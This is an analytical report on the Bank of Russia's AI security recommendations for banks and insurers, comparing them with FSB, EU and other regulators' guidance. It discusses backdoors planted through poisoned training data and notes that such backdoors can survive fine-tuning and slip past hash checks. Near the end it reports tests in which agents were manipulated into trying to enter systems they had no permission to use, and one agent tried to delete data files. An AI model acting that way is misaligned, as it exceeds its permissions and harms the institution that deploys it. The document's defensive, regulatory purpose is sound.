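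*Data provenance* shows where the training data came from. This is useful when the sources are few and known, such as three credit bureaus. For a large language model, the record may name only a collection of billions of web pages. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, and such a record would not reveal them.

A threat model that covers both outside and inside attackers shows that the supplier has thought about its own employees. The bank should confirm that it exists and also read it, since a supplier can copy one from a template.

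Small institutions will struggle to get most of this evidence. A regional insurer that buys one chatbot has little power to demand test reports from a large technology company. The supplier may receive a different questionnaire from each of its forty clients. A shared method would save work on both sides. Alfa-Bank and the AI Alliance, an industry group, announced a working group on managing model risk in November 2026, according to a press release in Vedomosti. That group might be a suitable place to develop the method.

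### Integrity checks, data and contracts

The Bank recommends that institutions use FSTEC-certified tools to protect the integrity of suppliers' data and models throughout the supply chain. A free program can calculate the same hash as a certified one, but certification gives some assurance that the tool works properly and that nobody has built in a way to bypass it. Organisations under Decree 250 already have a limited choice of tools, because since January 2025 they may not use security products from countries that Russia regards as unfriendly.

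An integrity check requires access to the model file. If a bank uses a model over the internet, the file stays with the supplier, who can replace it without telling anyone. The bank can instead send the model the same few hundred test questions every day and check whether the answers change. This will reveal a new version that answers those questions differently, but not a change that affects only other questions.

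The Bank advises institutions to give suppliers only "cleaned", anonymised, synthetic or specially prepared data when a supplier trains a model on their data. Synthetic data is invented records that resemble real ones. In the survey, 24% of institutions using or piloting AI used it to create synthetic data, as did seven of the twelve systemically important banks.

Synthetic data protects clients but can leave out rare cases. Suppose a bank has a million payments, of which 200 are fraudulent, and six of those involve an unusual method. A program that generates synthetic data by imitating the general pattern may not reproduce those six, so the supplier's model won't learn the method. If the program copies the six closely, the model will learn it, but the supplier may be able to recognise the real victims. The bank should therefore test the finished model on its own real fraud cases, which it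 can do without giving them to the supplier.

This advice covers only training, but a model in use also receives client data with almost every question. Institutions complained in the survey that they had no mechanism for processing banking secrets outside their own systems. The Bank of Russia helped draft a bill that would let financial institutions pass such secrets to cloud providers when they outsource work. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, was considering the bill in November 2025.

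The Bank's last recommendation on suppliers is that contracts make them liable for breaches of information security in their AI services and require them to report weaknesses and incidents in good time.

How much these clauses protect a bank depends on their terms. If a contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees of 10 million roubles and a leak costs the bank 200 million, the bank recovers 5% of its loss. Liability for security breaches also probably doesn't cover hallucinations or an outdated model, since neither involves a breach. A bank that wants compensation for these has to ask for it separately.

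"In good time" needs to be defined as a specific deadline, such as 24 hours, with a starting point. If the deadline runs only from when the supplier confirms an incident, an investigation can delay the warning for weeks. The bank should also ask for notice before the supplier changes the model, a step the Bank of Russia does not mention.

### A Chinese model on a bank's own servers

All of this assumes that there is a supplier to ask, but many Russian institutions use models whose developers they have no contract with. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download and run it. In the Bank's survey, 46% of institutions using or piloting AI used open solutions, and 54% chose foreign large language models. Of the foreign models in use, 77% were open.

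For example, Alfa-Bank, one of the systemically important banks, reported in early 2025 that it was introducing and testing the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to the magazine Expert. The magazine did not specify the version or where it ran, so the rest of this example concerns a hypothetical bank that downloads such a model and runs it on its own servers.

A bank has good reasons to run a foreign open-source model on its own systems. Client data stays inside the bank, so it doesn't pass banking secrets to an outside supplier. The developer cannot withdraw or change the copy the bank already has. Russian alternatives may also be weaker. In the survey, 62% of institutions using or piloting AI were satisfied with the supply of AI on the global market, but only 27% with the supply in Russia. *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states* (Bryanski and Fabrichnaya) quotes a senior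 Sberbank executive who expected a "sovereign" model to be at first "slower and not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek". A rival bank may also hesitate to depend on Sberbank for its AI.

The 14 factors look quite different without a contract.

| What the bank can do | Factors |
|---|---|
| Meet the factor itself | Conformity assessment of the servers; threat model; requirements for open-source components and a register of them; its own risk assessment |
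| Do work that a supplier would normally do | Documented protections; security audits; licence audits; software inventory; vulnerability analysis and penetration tests; monitoring and incident response |
| Rely on what the developer chooses to publish | Bug bounty participation; evidence of secure development; certification of that development; data provenance |

With enough effort, the bank can deal with 10 of the 14 factors, and the model would pass if the bank's method simply counted them. But three of the other four concern how the developer built and trained the model. The bank could have excellent servers, a careful threat model and a clean penetration test, and still know almost nothing about what was in the training data.

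A Russian company that hosts the model could sign a contract, supply audit reports and accept liability. This would give the bank legal recourse and save it a lot of work, but the company downloaded the same file and knows no more about the training than the bank does. Research ties do not solve this problem either. In February 2025, Sberbank planned joint projects with Chinese researchers (Business Day, 2025), but working together on research does not oblige scientists to tell the bank about weaknesses in a model.

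### What an integrity check shows

If the developer publishes a hash with the model and the bank's copy matches it, the bank knows that nobody altered the file between publication and download, provided the published hash is genuine.

A matching hash is no evidence that the original model was sound. If the developer published the model with a backdoor, every faithful copy has the same backdoor and the same hash. Using an FSTEC-certified tool to check the hash does not solve this, because the tool would correctly report that the file is unchanged.

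The check still has some value if the model is flawed, because when researchers find a fault in a particular version, the bank can tell at once whether it has that version. Many people look for faults in a widely used model, but none of them has promised to tell the bank. An employee therefore has to follow news about the model, much as the bank follows reports about its software libraries.

Large models often need compression to fit on a bank's hardware, and volunteers publish compressed copies. Compression changes the numbers in the file, so these copies can't match the developer's hash. The bank should download the original, check it, compress it and record a new hash for the result. If it trains the model further on its own data, it needs to record another hash. Some file formats can contain a program that runs when the server opens the file, so a bank should accept only data-only formats.

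### Limiting what the model can do

Since the bank cannot establish how the developer trained the model, it should limit the harm a flaw could do. It can block the server's internet access so that no hidden program can send out client data. It can also choose the model's tasks with care. A backdoor in a model that summarises internal memos might at worst produce misleading summaries, but it could cost millions if the model had access to payments.

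In the survey, institutions used or piloted generative AI most often in IT, including software development (38%). One easily overlooked risk is that a manipulated model could write a weakness into a bank's payment software, where it would remain even after the bank deleted the model. The bank should therefore have someone review the code as carefully as they would review code from an unknown author.

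A separate check on requests and answers also helps because it works with any model. Alfa-Bank, which described such a system in October 2026, uses it in all its client services with generative AI. It applies stricter rules to the AI's answers than to clients' messages. But other large language models did 95% of the labelling for the system's training data, so it may miss the same problems they do. Alfa-Bank published no error rates.

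The Bank of Russia recommends a register of open-source models, which makes it possible to find where a flawed model is in use. Its recommendations on naming infrastructure objects note that banks must already keep track of their IT infrastructure under a binding regulation on operational reliability. Banks could therefore add the models to the same records.

The register matters more as systems grow more complicated. In November 2026 Alfa-Bank announced a system of several AI agents for processing documents, according to a press release in Vedomosti. If a bank's system has eight agents and five of them use the same downloaded model, a fault in that model affects all five. Without a register, staff might replace the model in the agent where they found the fault and leave it running in the other four.

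## Cost, shortage of specialists and the move towards binding rules

Following the Recommendations takes money and specialists. The experts interviewed by the magazine Expert in June 2026 thought the Recommendations were good but would be expensive to follow.

PSB told the magazine that it already had a threat model for AI, with separate security approaches for the models it trains and for generative AI. DOM.RF Bank said it had no separate threat model for AI. Dmitry Nikishov, its vice president for information security, said that protecting AI was a new process and would need investment. He also expected the document to make the work easier, because the bank could use methods the regulator had already developed.

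Both are among the twelve systemically important banks that Interfax listed in November 2025. If one of the twelve had no threat model for AI, most smaller institutions probably had none either.

The experts in Kommersant were more critical. They objected to the confirmation of payments, and they also expected higher costs and substantial changes to infrastructure that banks have already built. Logging, for example, can be expensive to add. If a bank handles a million payments a day and logs five kilobytes for each, the log grows by about 1.8 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store. But if the fraud model was not designed to keep its inputs, programmers have to change software connected to the payment system, and the bank has to test that system again before relying on it.

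### What protection might cost

Nobody seems to have published a cost estimate in roubles, so the figures here are only an illustration. If a basic programme employed two specialists at 6 million roubles a year each and spent 8 million a year on tools and a penetration test, it would cost 20 million roubles a year.

| Institution | Yearly spending on AI | Cost of the programme as a share |
|---|---|---|
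| Large bank | 10 billion roubles | 0.2% |
| Medium-sized bank | 200 million roubles | 10% |
| Regional insurer with one chatbot | 15 million roubles | 133% |

The large bank has more models and would need more than two specialists, but even a programme ten times as expensive would add only 2% to its spending on AI. Expert reported that Vadim Kulik, then a deputy chairman of VTB's management board, said in 2025 that the bank had earned "tens of billions of roubles" from AI. If VTB's own figure is even roughly right, the bank can afford the protections.

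The insurer should not buy the full programme, and the Bank of Russia's advice on proportionate measures does not require it to. It could keep client data out of the chatbot, limit the number of requests and ask the supplier for test results. Ten insurers could also share one team for 2 million roubles each. The team would miss the same kinds of problems at all ten, but most of them would otherwise have no team.

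Smaller institutions already trailed larger ones in using AI before the Recommendations came out. T. N. Zverkova of Orenburg State University wrote in *Интеграция искусственного интеллекта в банковские ИТ-инфраструктуры* (2024) that small and medium-sized banks were not yet ready to use AI on a large scale. The Bank of Russia said a year later that AI was widespread at the largest banks, and that this was possibly because they had the money to develop it. The cost of security widens this gap, since a small bank may reasonably decide that a model is not worth having if it must also pay to protect it.

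Some of the spending would have happened anyway. In December 2025, TASS's *More than 80% financial majors to roll out AI Security programs* reported on a survey by the FinTech Association and Swordfish Security, a company that works in this field. Respondents had these plans for 2026:

| Plan | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Train staff in AI security | 88% |
| Develop an internal policy | 75% |
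| Introduce protective tools | 63% |
| Audit or test AI systems | 62% |

These were large companies' plans, and the companies may not fund everything they announced. Still, the Recommendations cover all four kinds of work the companies were planning, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole cost of AI security to the Recommendations.

### Who can do the work

Sergei Vasilenko, head of the traders' community Exchange Algorithm, told Expert that Russia has only a handful of specialists who can both build and protect machine-learning models. Employers compete for them with salaries and bonuses. He said that traditional security specialists do not know how to test for poisoned data, introduce digital marks or train models confidentially. Tikhon Pavlov, head of research and development at the financial company Viking, said that universities do not teach these skills.

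"A handful" is probably an exaggeration, since the largest banks have been building models for years and some of their developers must know how to attack one. Both men also work in trading, and neither gave a count. But their explanation is plausible, because the job combines two professions. A security specialist who knows how intruders get into a network may never have trained a model, and a data scientist who can see that a label is suspicious may not think about who could have changed it.

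Most of the 21 measures do not need someone with both skills.

| Work | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Encryption, access rights, logs, request limits, integrity checks | Security staff |
| Checking labels, combining models, retraining | Data scientists |
| Simple digital marks, such as invented client records | Either |
| Searching for backdoors, confidential training, attacks on models | Specialists, or the two groups working together |

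An institution with few specialists should therefore start with the first three rows. For the last row, it could pair a security employee with a data scientist for a few weeks on one important model. They will miss some problems an expert would find, but they will learn, and the institution will know better what to ask of an outside tester.

If every institution tried to hire at once, salaries would rise faster than the number of specialists. Suppose 200 people in the country can test a model properly, and each test takes one of them ten working days. At 220 working days a year, they can do 4,400 tests, which is enough to test 4,400 models once a year but only about 370 every month. The Bank recommends a test for poisoning after training, and many fraud models need frequent retraining, so institutions will have to automate most of these tests.

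### How much attack there has been

*AI Goes Dark Side*, published by www1.ru, cites Spikatel's monitoring centre as reporting that attacks on the Russian financial sector rose 28% in January to April 2026 compared with the same period of 2025. Attackers used AI tools in about 16% of cases. The security company F6 had seen mainly isolated attempts to automate attacks with AI in 2025, but now recorded them every day. Kaspersky also confirmed the increase in attacks.

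All three companies sell protection against such attacks, and in many cases they can only guess whether a criminal used AI. A well-written phishing message may come from a language model or a person.

Even if Spikatel's figures are right, AI does not explain the whole increase. For every 100 attacks in early 2025, there were 128 a year later. If 16% of those 128 involved AI, about 107.5 did not. Attacks without AI therefore rose by at least 7.5%, even on the extreme assumption that no attacks used AI the year before.

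Banks described the situation in more moderate terms. Sergei Zorin, deputy chairman of the board of the smaller Tsifra Bank, said that AI-assisted attacks were not yet widespread but had become "more elegant" and harder to detect. Alfa-Bank saw a similar trend, and Sber and T-Bank recorded more frequent attacks.

These figures are weak support for the Recommendations because they cover attacks that *use* AI, while the Recommendations mainly concern attacks *on* AI. A criminal who imitates a grandson's voice to get money from a pensioner does not attack the bank's models, so training data checks and ensembles would not have protected the pensioner. The two kinds of attack overlap when a criminal uses AI to find payments that a fraud model will let through.

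In a survey by the FinTech Association and Swordfish Security, more than a quarter of respondents reported several security incidents related to attacks on AI systems. In the Bank of Russia's survey, most institutions with AI reported almost no such incidents. The samples differed, and a company that looks for attacks will find more of them. Neither survey shows how much harm the attacks did.

Dmitry Lesnov of the brokerage Finam told Expert that there were no known cases in Russia of an attack using AI that ended in theft from a financial organisation. This is only partly reassuring, because banks have good reasons to keep a theft quiet. A payment crafted to get past a fraud model also looks much like any other fraud afterwards, so the bank may not know that its model was targeted.

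Expert's foreign example is Moonwell, a blockchain-based financial service whose users lost $1.8 million because of an error in code written with the help of the AI model Claude. Nobody had attacked an AI model, so the case supports reviewing AI-written code more than it supports most of the 21 measures.

A bank can at least calculate how likely an incident would have to be for protection to pay. Suppose the 20-million programme halves the chance of an incident that would cost a medium-sized bank 400 million roubles. The programme breaks even if the yearly chance without it is

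20 / (0.5 × 400) = 10%.

If 300 such banks each had a 10% chance of an incident each year, there would be about 30 incidents a year, and it would be hard to hide them all. The true chance for a typical bank is probably lower, so the bank should choose a cheaper set of measures. For a large bank with a programme of 200 million and a possible loss of 20 billion, the break-even chance is only 2%. The calculation leaves out losses to clients and other institutions, so a regulator has reason to ask for more protection than a bank would choose for itself.

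According to Prime, the Bank of Russia noted in its December review of financial stability that institutions can also use AI to monitor, detect and respond to cyber threats. The bank was somewhat sceptical of the alarm over new models. It did not rule out that some statements about restricting access to them had commercial aims ahead of share offerings by American AI companies.

### Whether the advice will become binding

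Bulat Anderzhanov, who heads strategic development at the Association of Banks of Russia, told Expert that he expects institutions to gain experience with the recommendations before the most important requirements are written into regulations. The Bank of Russia also began with recommendations for two national security standards in 2024.

At the association's congress in May 2026, Bank of Russia governor Elvira Nabiullina called overregulation the main risk for AI at present, as reported in Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026). She wanted the law to define general concepts and encourage Russian models. She said detailed restrictions now, based on risks that she thought not everyone understood, would bring everything "to a standstill", and that the Bank preferred soft regulation.

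The bankers at the congress agreed with Nabiullina. Andrei Kostin, the head of VTB, said Russia was far behind the United States and China and needed the most liberal legislation possible. Vladimir Verkhoshinsky, the chief executive of Alfa-Bank, said there was no need to regulate at this stage and that, professionally speaking, it was impossible. Both run companies that would have to pay for stricter rules, so their agreement adds little to her argument.

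The history of defensive distillation supports her view. If a regulator had required banks to use it at the start of 2016, they would soon have been paying for a broken defence until the regulator changed the rule.

Other measures, such as a log of requests, a register of models and a named person who can switch a system off, will stay useful whatever attacks appear next. A supervisor can also check fairly easily whether an institution has them. If the Bank makes part of the Recommendations binding, these measures are the most sensible candidates. It would also make sense to add a duty to report serious incidents, which the Recommendations do not contain.

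The Bank of Russia already regulates some models closely, so Verkhoshinsky's "impossible" is too strong. Under the internal ratings-based approach, large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against loans. According to Interfax's *Russian Central Bank Governor Nabiullina advises banks to test AI models in-house* (2026), only systemically important banks with assets of at least 500 billion roubles can apply, and four have permission: Sberbank, VTB, Alfa-Bank and Raiffeisenbank. The Bank of Russia checks each model to make sure the bank has enough data and has not rigged the result.

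In April 2026 Kulik proposed using AI in these calculations. Nabiullina replied that the Bank's checks take several months, while AI models need recalibrating several times a month. A model would therefore change many times before the Bank approved its first version. She thought the Bank would need its own AI to do the checks. Capital requirements stay as they are until the Bank decides otherwise, and she advised banks to practise using AI on their internal processes first.

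A binding rule on AI security would have the same problem if the Bank had to approve every version of a model. The Bank could avoid this by requiring institutions to test each version themselves and keep the results, and then inspecting a sample.

The Bank's published plans suggest that it will continue to give advice for some time. Prime's *ЦБ продолжит содействовать внедрению ИИ для повышения качества финуслуг* (2026) summarised the Bank's draft strategy for the financial market in 2027–2029. The Bank intends to keep promoting AI and to expand a pilot project, in which AI explains the terms and risks of financial services to consumers, to include banks on an advisory basis. A serious incident at a large bank could change these plans quickly.

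### Rules from outside the Bank of Russia

Presidential Decree 250 already makes a deputy head responsible for security. Other state bodies are also writing binding rules, which only partly overlap with the Recommendations.

| Rule | Status | Institutions affected | Overlap with the Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSTEC's order on personal data | Draft published on 24 July 2026, with an expected start on 1 September | Nearly all, since they hold clients' data | Protection of AI systems that process personal data |
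| Federal law on large AI models | In force from 1 September 2026, with some provisions from 1 March 2027 | Those that develop or use large models | Security measures and documentation, for developers of two classes of Russian model |

FSTEC's draft replaces the list of measures that organisations must take to protect personal data in their information systems. According to CNews' *В России введут требования к защите персональных данных при использовании ИИ* (2026), the draft adds the protection of information when an organisation uses AI. It also requires organisations to assess how well their measures work, using an indicator called the "maturity level".

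The assessment is the bigger change for a bank. An institution can adopt a policy in response to the Recommendations and never find out whether the policy works. With a compulsory indicator, it has to produce a result that somebody can question. An institution with a weak model could still score highly, because it may have mature procedures for passwords and backups but not know how to test for a backdoor.

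The order covers AI only where there is personal data to protect, as in a model that scores borrowers. A model that predicts how much cash an ATM will need at the weekend, or one that values bonds, may use no personal data. Someone could still poison either model and cause a loss, and the institution would have only the Recommendations and its general security rules to follow.

FSTEC's Order 117, which took effect on 1 March 2026, already sets requirements for AI in government information systems. It applies to state bodies, state institutions and state unitary enterprises, but not to ordinary commercial banks. However, a supplier that sells the same AI product to a ministry and a bank may decide to meet the stricter standard for both.

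### The federal law on AI

Russia's AI bill became law in July 2026. The Digital Development Ministry had published its version in March, when the law was expected to take effect on 1 September 2027. The final text took effect a year earlier than expected but is much narrower.

The first version of the law covered the whole AI market, with provisions on liability, "trusted" models and a ban on cross-border AI. *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Denuo, explains that a presidential council on civil legislation criticised the draft for contradicting the Civil Code and undermining copyright. Parliament dropped all three provisions. The president signed the law, and the state published it on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

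The law covers only large foundation models. *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, lists three conditions, all of which a model must meet: it has at least one billion parameters, it can serve as a basis for other software, and it suits many different tasks.

Most models that decide on loans and payments fall outside this definition. For example, a scoring model made of 1,000 decision trees with 64 end points each contains fewer than 200,000 numbers, about one five-thousandth of the threshold, and performs only one task. The chatbot in the same bank's app is probably covered if it runs on a model with eight billion parameters. The Recommendations apply to both, but the new law changes almost nothing for scoring and fraud detection.

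The law creates two privileged classes of large model. Models in both classes need a Russian-controlled developer, Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and confirmation that they comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A Russian company carries out every stage | A Russian company determines the essential characteristics |
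| Foreign components | The developer must be able to reproduce the whole process, including training | Allowed under an open-source licence |

From March 2027, developers of these models must take organisational and technical measures to secure them, set rules for operating them, and keep documentation that lets others assess the models' security. These duties are the part of the law closest to the Recommendations. Denuo notes that the law does not list the security measures, so the government will probably have to specify them.

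Pepeliaev Group reads the law as counting companies that develop an existing model further as developers, so a bank that trains a downloaded model on its own data may be one. The bank would have the security duties only if the model is sovereign or national. According to SecurityLab's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026), Sber would fit the sovereign class and Yandex the national one.

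A bank would know more about a model with sovereign status than about a Chinese model from the internet. If the developer can repeat the whole training, it must know which data it used, and it can remove a poisoned document and train again. National status is weaker evidence. Denuo mentions the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek as typical open bases on which businesses build. A backdoor in the base model may survive a Russian company's further training, and a check of the model's moral values is unlikely to find the trigger.

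The law's provisions on the choice of model could cost banks the most. The government may define cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said in a September 2026 Vesti report that the law contains no bans but makes it possible to require Russian models in certain sectors. Interfax gives government information systems as an example of a sensitive area. Denuo expects the two statuses to also open access to regulated industries, which include banking.

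Foreign-made language models are common in Russian finance. If the government extended the requirement to banks, many would have to replace their model, possibly with one from Sber, their largest competitor, then test the new model and rewrite the software around it. Denuo reports a transition period until 1 September 2032 for existing systems.

The bill that deputies approved at first reading allowed federal laws and presidential acts to set special rules for large models used against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, according to the Moscow city news agency's *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026). Banks have to check clients and payments for both, so a bank that uses a language model to summarise suspicious transactions could face binding rules on that model well before it faces any on its credit scoring.

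Much depends on the government's detailed rules. RBC's *Свобода или регулирование* (2026) reported in September that the law did not yet restrict developers, though experts saw possible barriers for companies later. In late November an expert told Business FM that a document from the Digital Development Ministry could slow down Russian models with bureaucratic obstacles. Parliament removed the provisions on liability, so a bank whose supplier's model fails must still rely on its contract and ordinary civil law.

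## What financial regulators elsewhere ask for

Like the Bank of Russia, several regulators elsewhere published voluntary guidance on AI in finance in 2026, although the European Union has binding laws. The Recommendations stand out mainly because they deal almost entirely with security and cover it in more technical detail than the guidance from elsewhere.

### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

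The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including Russia. On 10 June 2026, six days before the Recommendations came out, it published a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Four of the report's 12 practices cover how an institution governs AI as a whole, six cover how it manages each use of AI, and two cover cyber risk and suppliers.

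In its press release, the FSB (2026) said that it did not intend to set an international standard or prescribe one approach. It also said that it had not developed the practices to address the recent risks from frontier models, the most advanced AI, although some of the practices would help. An institution worried about attackers who use such models therefore also needs other guidance.

The final report came out on 15 October. The practices remained voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

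### The European Union's binding rules

Two EU laws cover most of these topics. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers all their information technology, with or without AI. Firms must report major incidents to their supervisors, test their systems and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers.

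The EU's AI Act applies to every industry and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk uses. These include assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not detecting financial fraud. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, until as late as December 2027 for credit scoring.

The AI Act and the Recommendations set nearly opposite priorities for a bank that uses one model for credit scoring and another for fraud detection. The AI Act requires human oversight of the scoring model but not of the fraud model. Paragraph 2.5 of the Recommendations gives payments as its first example of a process that a person should check, and it is unclear whether lending counts as critical. EU legislators were thinking mainly of applicants who might be unfairly refused a loan, while the Bank of Russia was thinking mainly of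 institutions whose operations might fail.

Expert wrote in June 2026 that the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, had drawn up similar recommendations for banks in 2021. This seems to be a mistake. The Authority published a discussion paper on machine learning that year, but it was about the models banks use to calculate their capital requirements and contained no advice on stopping attacks.

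### Three approaches compared

| | The Recommendations | FSB practices | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Advisory | Voluntary | Binding |
| Scope | Information security and operational reliability | Governance, performance, explainability, security and suppliers | All financial IT (DORA); safety and fundamental rights (AI Act) |
| Human oversight | A person validates automated results in critical processes with high risk | Six common forms, chosen by risk, autonomy and other factors | Competent people with authority to intervene in high-risk AI |
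| Suppliers | 14 factors for judging trust; contract terms on liability and incidents | Audit rights, exit plans and limits on dependence | Compulsory contract terms and a register; direct oversight of critical suppliers |
| Responsibility | Deputy head in charge of security | Board and senior management | Management body, under DORA |
| Detail on attacks | Eight threats, six tactics and 21 protective measures | General security measures, with references to outside catalogues | Main kinds of attack, without methods of defence |

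The Bank of Russia's Code of Ethics covers some of the subjects missing from the recommendations, so an institution that follows both documents is closer to the FSB's practices than the table suggests.

### Detail on attacks

The Recommendations are the most useful of these texts to a security employee who has never protected a model. The employee can look up data poisoning in Appendix 3, find the protections against it and read in Appendix 4 what each one involves. The EU's AI Act also lists poisoned data, altered inputs and attacks on confidentiality, but leaves the defences to developers and technical standards.

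The FSB refers institutions to three outside sources: OWASP's lists of security risks, MITRE ATLAS, and a classification of attacks by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OWASP and MITRE keep theirs up to date, so the FSB's reference to OWASP remained valid when OWASP published a new list in August 2026. The Bank of Russia's appendices did not change, but the Bank gets part of the same benefit by referring institutions to FSTEC's threat database.

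The FSB's approach suits a large bank with staff who can turn a catalogue into a work plan. A regional insurer would probably find the Bank of Russia's table more useful, despite its gaps. The table's greater detail also leaves more room for mistakes, such as the advice to dilute poisoned data. The FSB avoided that kind of mistake mostly by not discussing methods.

On general security the FSB goes further than the Bank. It advises institutions to:

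- divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the most valuable systems;
- find and control "shadow AI", the tools that employees use without permission;
- install security updates promptly, and block known attacks in some other way until an update is ready;
- use AI in their own defence, for example to find weaknesses in code;
- share information about incidents and near misses with other institutions.

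The Recommendations omit network design, but this does little harm because Russian banks have other rules and standards for ordinary cybersecurity. The last item is a more serious gap, because a gang that gets a payment past one bank's fraud model will probably try the same payment at other banks, and a warning from the first bank could save them money.

### Oversight of people and agents

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) considers human oversight effective only if the person overseeing the system has enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Paragraph 2.5 covers only authority. The FSB also advises institutions to reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions, to have people who did not design the system monitor it, and to investigate when reviewers approve everything an agent recommends.

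The six forms of oversight make it easier to match human involvement to the risk. They range from a person approving every decision to a "kill switch" that stops the system, and include a customer's right to appeal. In the FSB's example, a person approves every health insurance claim because accuracy matters more than speed. A chatbot answers routine questions by itself and calls an employee when the customer seems frustrated. If the Bank of Russia had offered a similar choice, the dispute over whether staff must confirm every payment might not have arisen.

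The two texts differ most on AI agents, which the Bank mentions only as items to list in an inventory. The FSB advises giving agents and their sub-agents only the permissions they need, and giving each agent its own identifier so that staff can trace what it did. For agents that handle money, it suggests requiring human approval or two authorisations above a certain sum, blocking direct access to payment systems, and recording every transaction.

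There is some evidence that such limits are necessary. According to DIGIT, the final report describes a large life insurance company that tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. During these tests, one agent tried to delete data files.

### Suppliers and named responsibility

The Bank of Russia concentrates on whether an institution can trust its supplier. For high-risk uses of AI, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) also advises having an exit strategy, such as a second supplier or the ability to do the work manually. Chapter 5 of the Recommendations does not advise this, although a foreign developer could withdraw its model from Russian clients at short notice.

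When a supplier will not reveal enough about its model, the Financial Stability Board suggests compensating controls. The institution can test the model more thoroughly itself, use it only for low-risk work at first, or ask for a contractual indemnity. If these are not enough, it may decide not to use the model. These suggestions would help a Russian bank that has downloaded a Chinese model and cannot find out how the developer trained it, but the bank would have nobody to give it an indemnity.

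Some international banks in the FSB's case studies read suppliers' release notes to catch new AI features that nobody has approved. This takes little effort. An accounting program that a bank approved last year may gain an AI assistant in its next update, and the bank's register of models will not include it.

The Bank of Russia is more precise about who is responsible for AI. Everyone in a bank can find out who the deputy head for security is, whereas each member of a ten-person board can easily leave AI to the others. But a security deputy has little influence over whether the bank should use AI in lending at all. That decision belongs to the board, as the FSB recommends. A bank could adopt both arrangements.

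### Customers in the UAE guidance

The central bank of the United Arab Emirates took a very different approach in its February 2026 guidance, which starts from consumers' rights. The National's *UAE Central Bank issues new guidelines on the use of AI* reported that institutions should ensure their AI does not discriminate against people or manipulate them. Customers should be able to ask for an explanation or a human review of an AI decision, and those who do not want AI to make the decision should have an alternative.

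The board and senior management are accountable for the AI and its results. Each institution should also have a documented governance system suited to its size and complexity.

If a bank's AI refuses a shopkeeper a loan, under the UAE guidance she can ask for the reasons and have a person review the case. The Recommendations do not provide for either request, but the Code has similar advice on human review and on letting customers refuse to deal with AI.

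### The United States and Singapore

The US Treasury published resources on AI in finance in the same month as the UAE guidance. According to The National, they were meant to speed up and widen the use of AI by improving cybersecurity and operational resilience. The Treasury thus treats security as a way to get more AI into banks, much as the Bank of Russia does.

American bank supervisors have given seemingly conflicting signals. Expert cited a Reuters report of 12 June 2026 that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency were tightening control over banks' use of AI. In July, Campbell (2026, *Bowman*) reported on a speech in which Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favored lighter regulation of low-risk uses.

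Supervisors can do both if they shift their attention from harmless uses to dangerous ones. The result then depends on who classifies a use as low-risk. In Russia the institution does, and a lower rating saves it money.

Bowman also chairs the FSB committee responsible for the 12 practices. The United States wanted the practices to be one of the results of its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Her preference for light-touch regulation may help explain why the FSB stressed that it was not setting a standard.

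The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on managing AI risk in November 2025. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. The third criterion is useful, and the Bank of Russia lacks it. Although paragraph 2.5 is about how much the AI does without a person, none of the eight factors in the Code measures this, so a model that advises a loan officer could receive the same rating as one that issues the loan itself.

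Singapore's approach resembles the FSB's, probably because Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Authority, led the FSB's work on AI.

### The Bank of Russia's reply to the FSB

The FSB invited comments until 22 July and published the replies in August. In *Response to Consultation*, the Bank of Russia largely approved of the practices. It described its own approach as similar and mentioned its Code of Ethics, but not the Recommendations.

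It nevertheless asked the FSB to add a large part of Chapter 2 of the Recommendations. Under the practice on cyber risk, it proposed all six groups of risk, almost word for word. A seventh item lists when institutions should consider these risks, such as when they choose a technology.

The Bank introduced the six groups to the FSB as risks that arise "when engaging third-party AI solution providers", but the Recommendations apply them to all AI, including models that an institution builds itself. The narrower wording looks like a drafting error, since a bank's own employees can also train a model on outdated data.

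The FSB already covers data drift under performance, hard-to-interpret models under explainability, and dependence on outside companies under suppliers, so the addition would have told its readers little that was new. The Bank of Russia wanted to group all three under security. That could help a security department see all three together, but it could also leave it responsible for faults that data scientists are better able to fix.

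The Bank's other requests were more original:

| Subject | What the Bank of Russia asked the FSB to add |
|---|---|
| Agents | More on systems in which several AI agents work together, including their cybersecurity |
| End of use | Advice on taking an AI system out of service |
| Strategy | Provisions on AI in an institution's strategic documents |
| Internal review | A role for staff who handle complaints and protect consumers |
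| Labelling | Labels on AI-generated material where clients might otherwise be misled or harmed |
| Interruptions | Employees who can take over when the AI is unavailable |
| Suppliers | Attention to legal compliance, training data and confidentiality, in the contract if necessary |
| Sales | The risk that AI sells people unsuitable products, deliberately or not |

The Recommendations omit several of these subjects or barely mention them. The Bank of Russia wanted the FSB to say more about the security of groups of agents, but gave the institutions it supervises no advice on it. Its closest advice on retiring a system is to erase old training data securely. Its six groups of risk do not include unsuitable sales. The Bank seems to know about these gaps, so a revision could naturally start with them.

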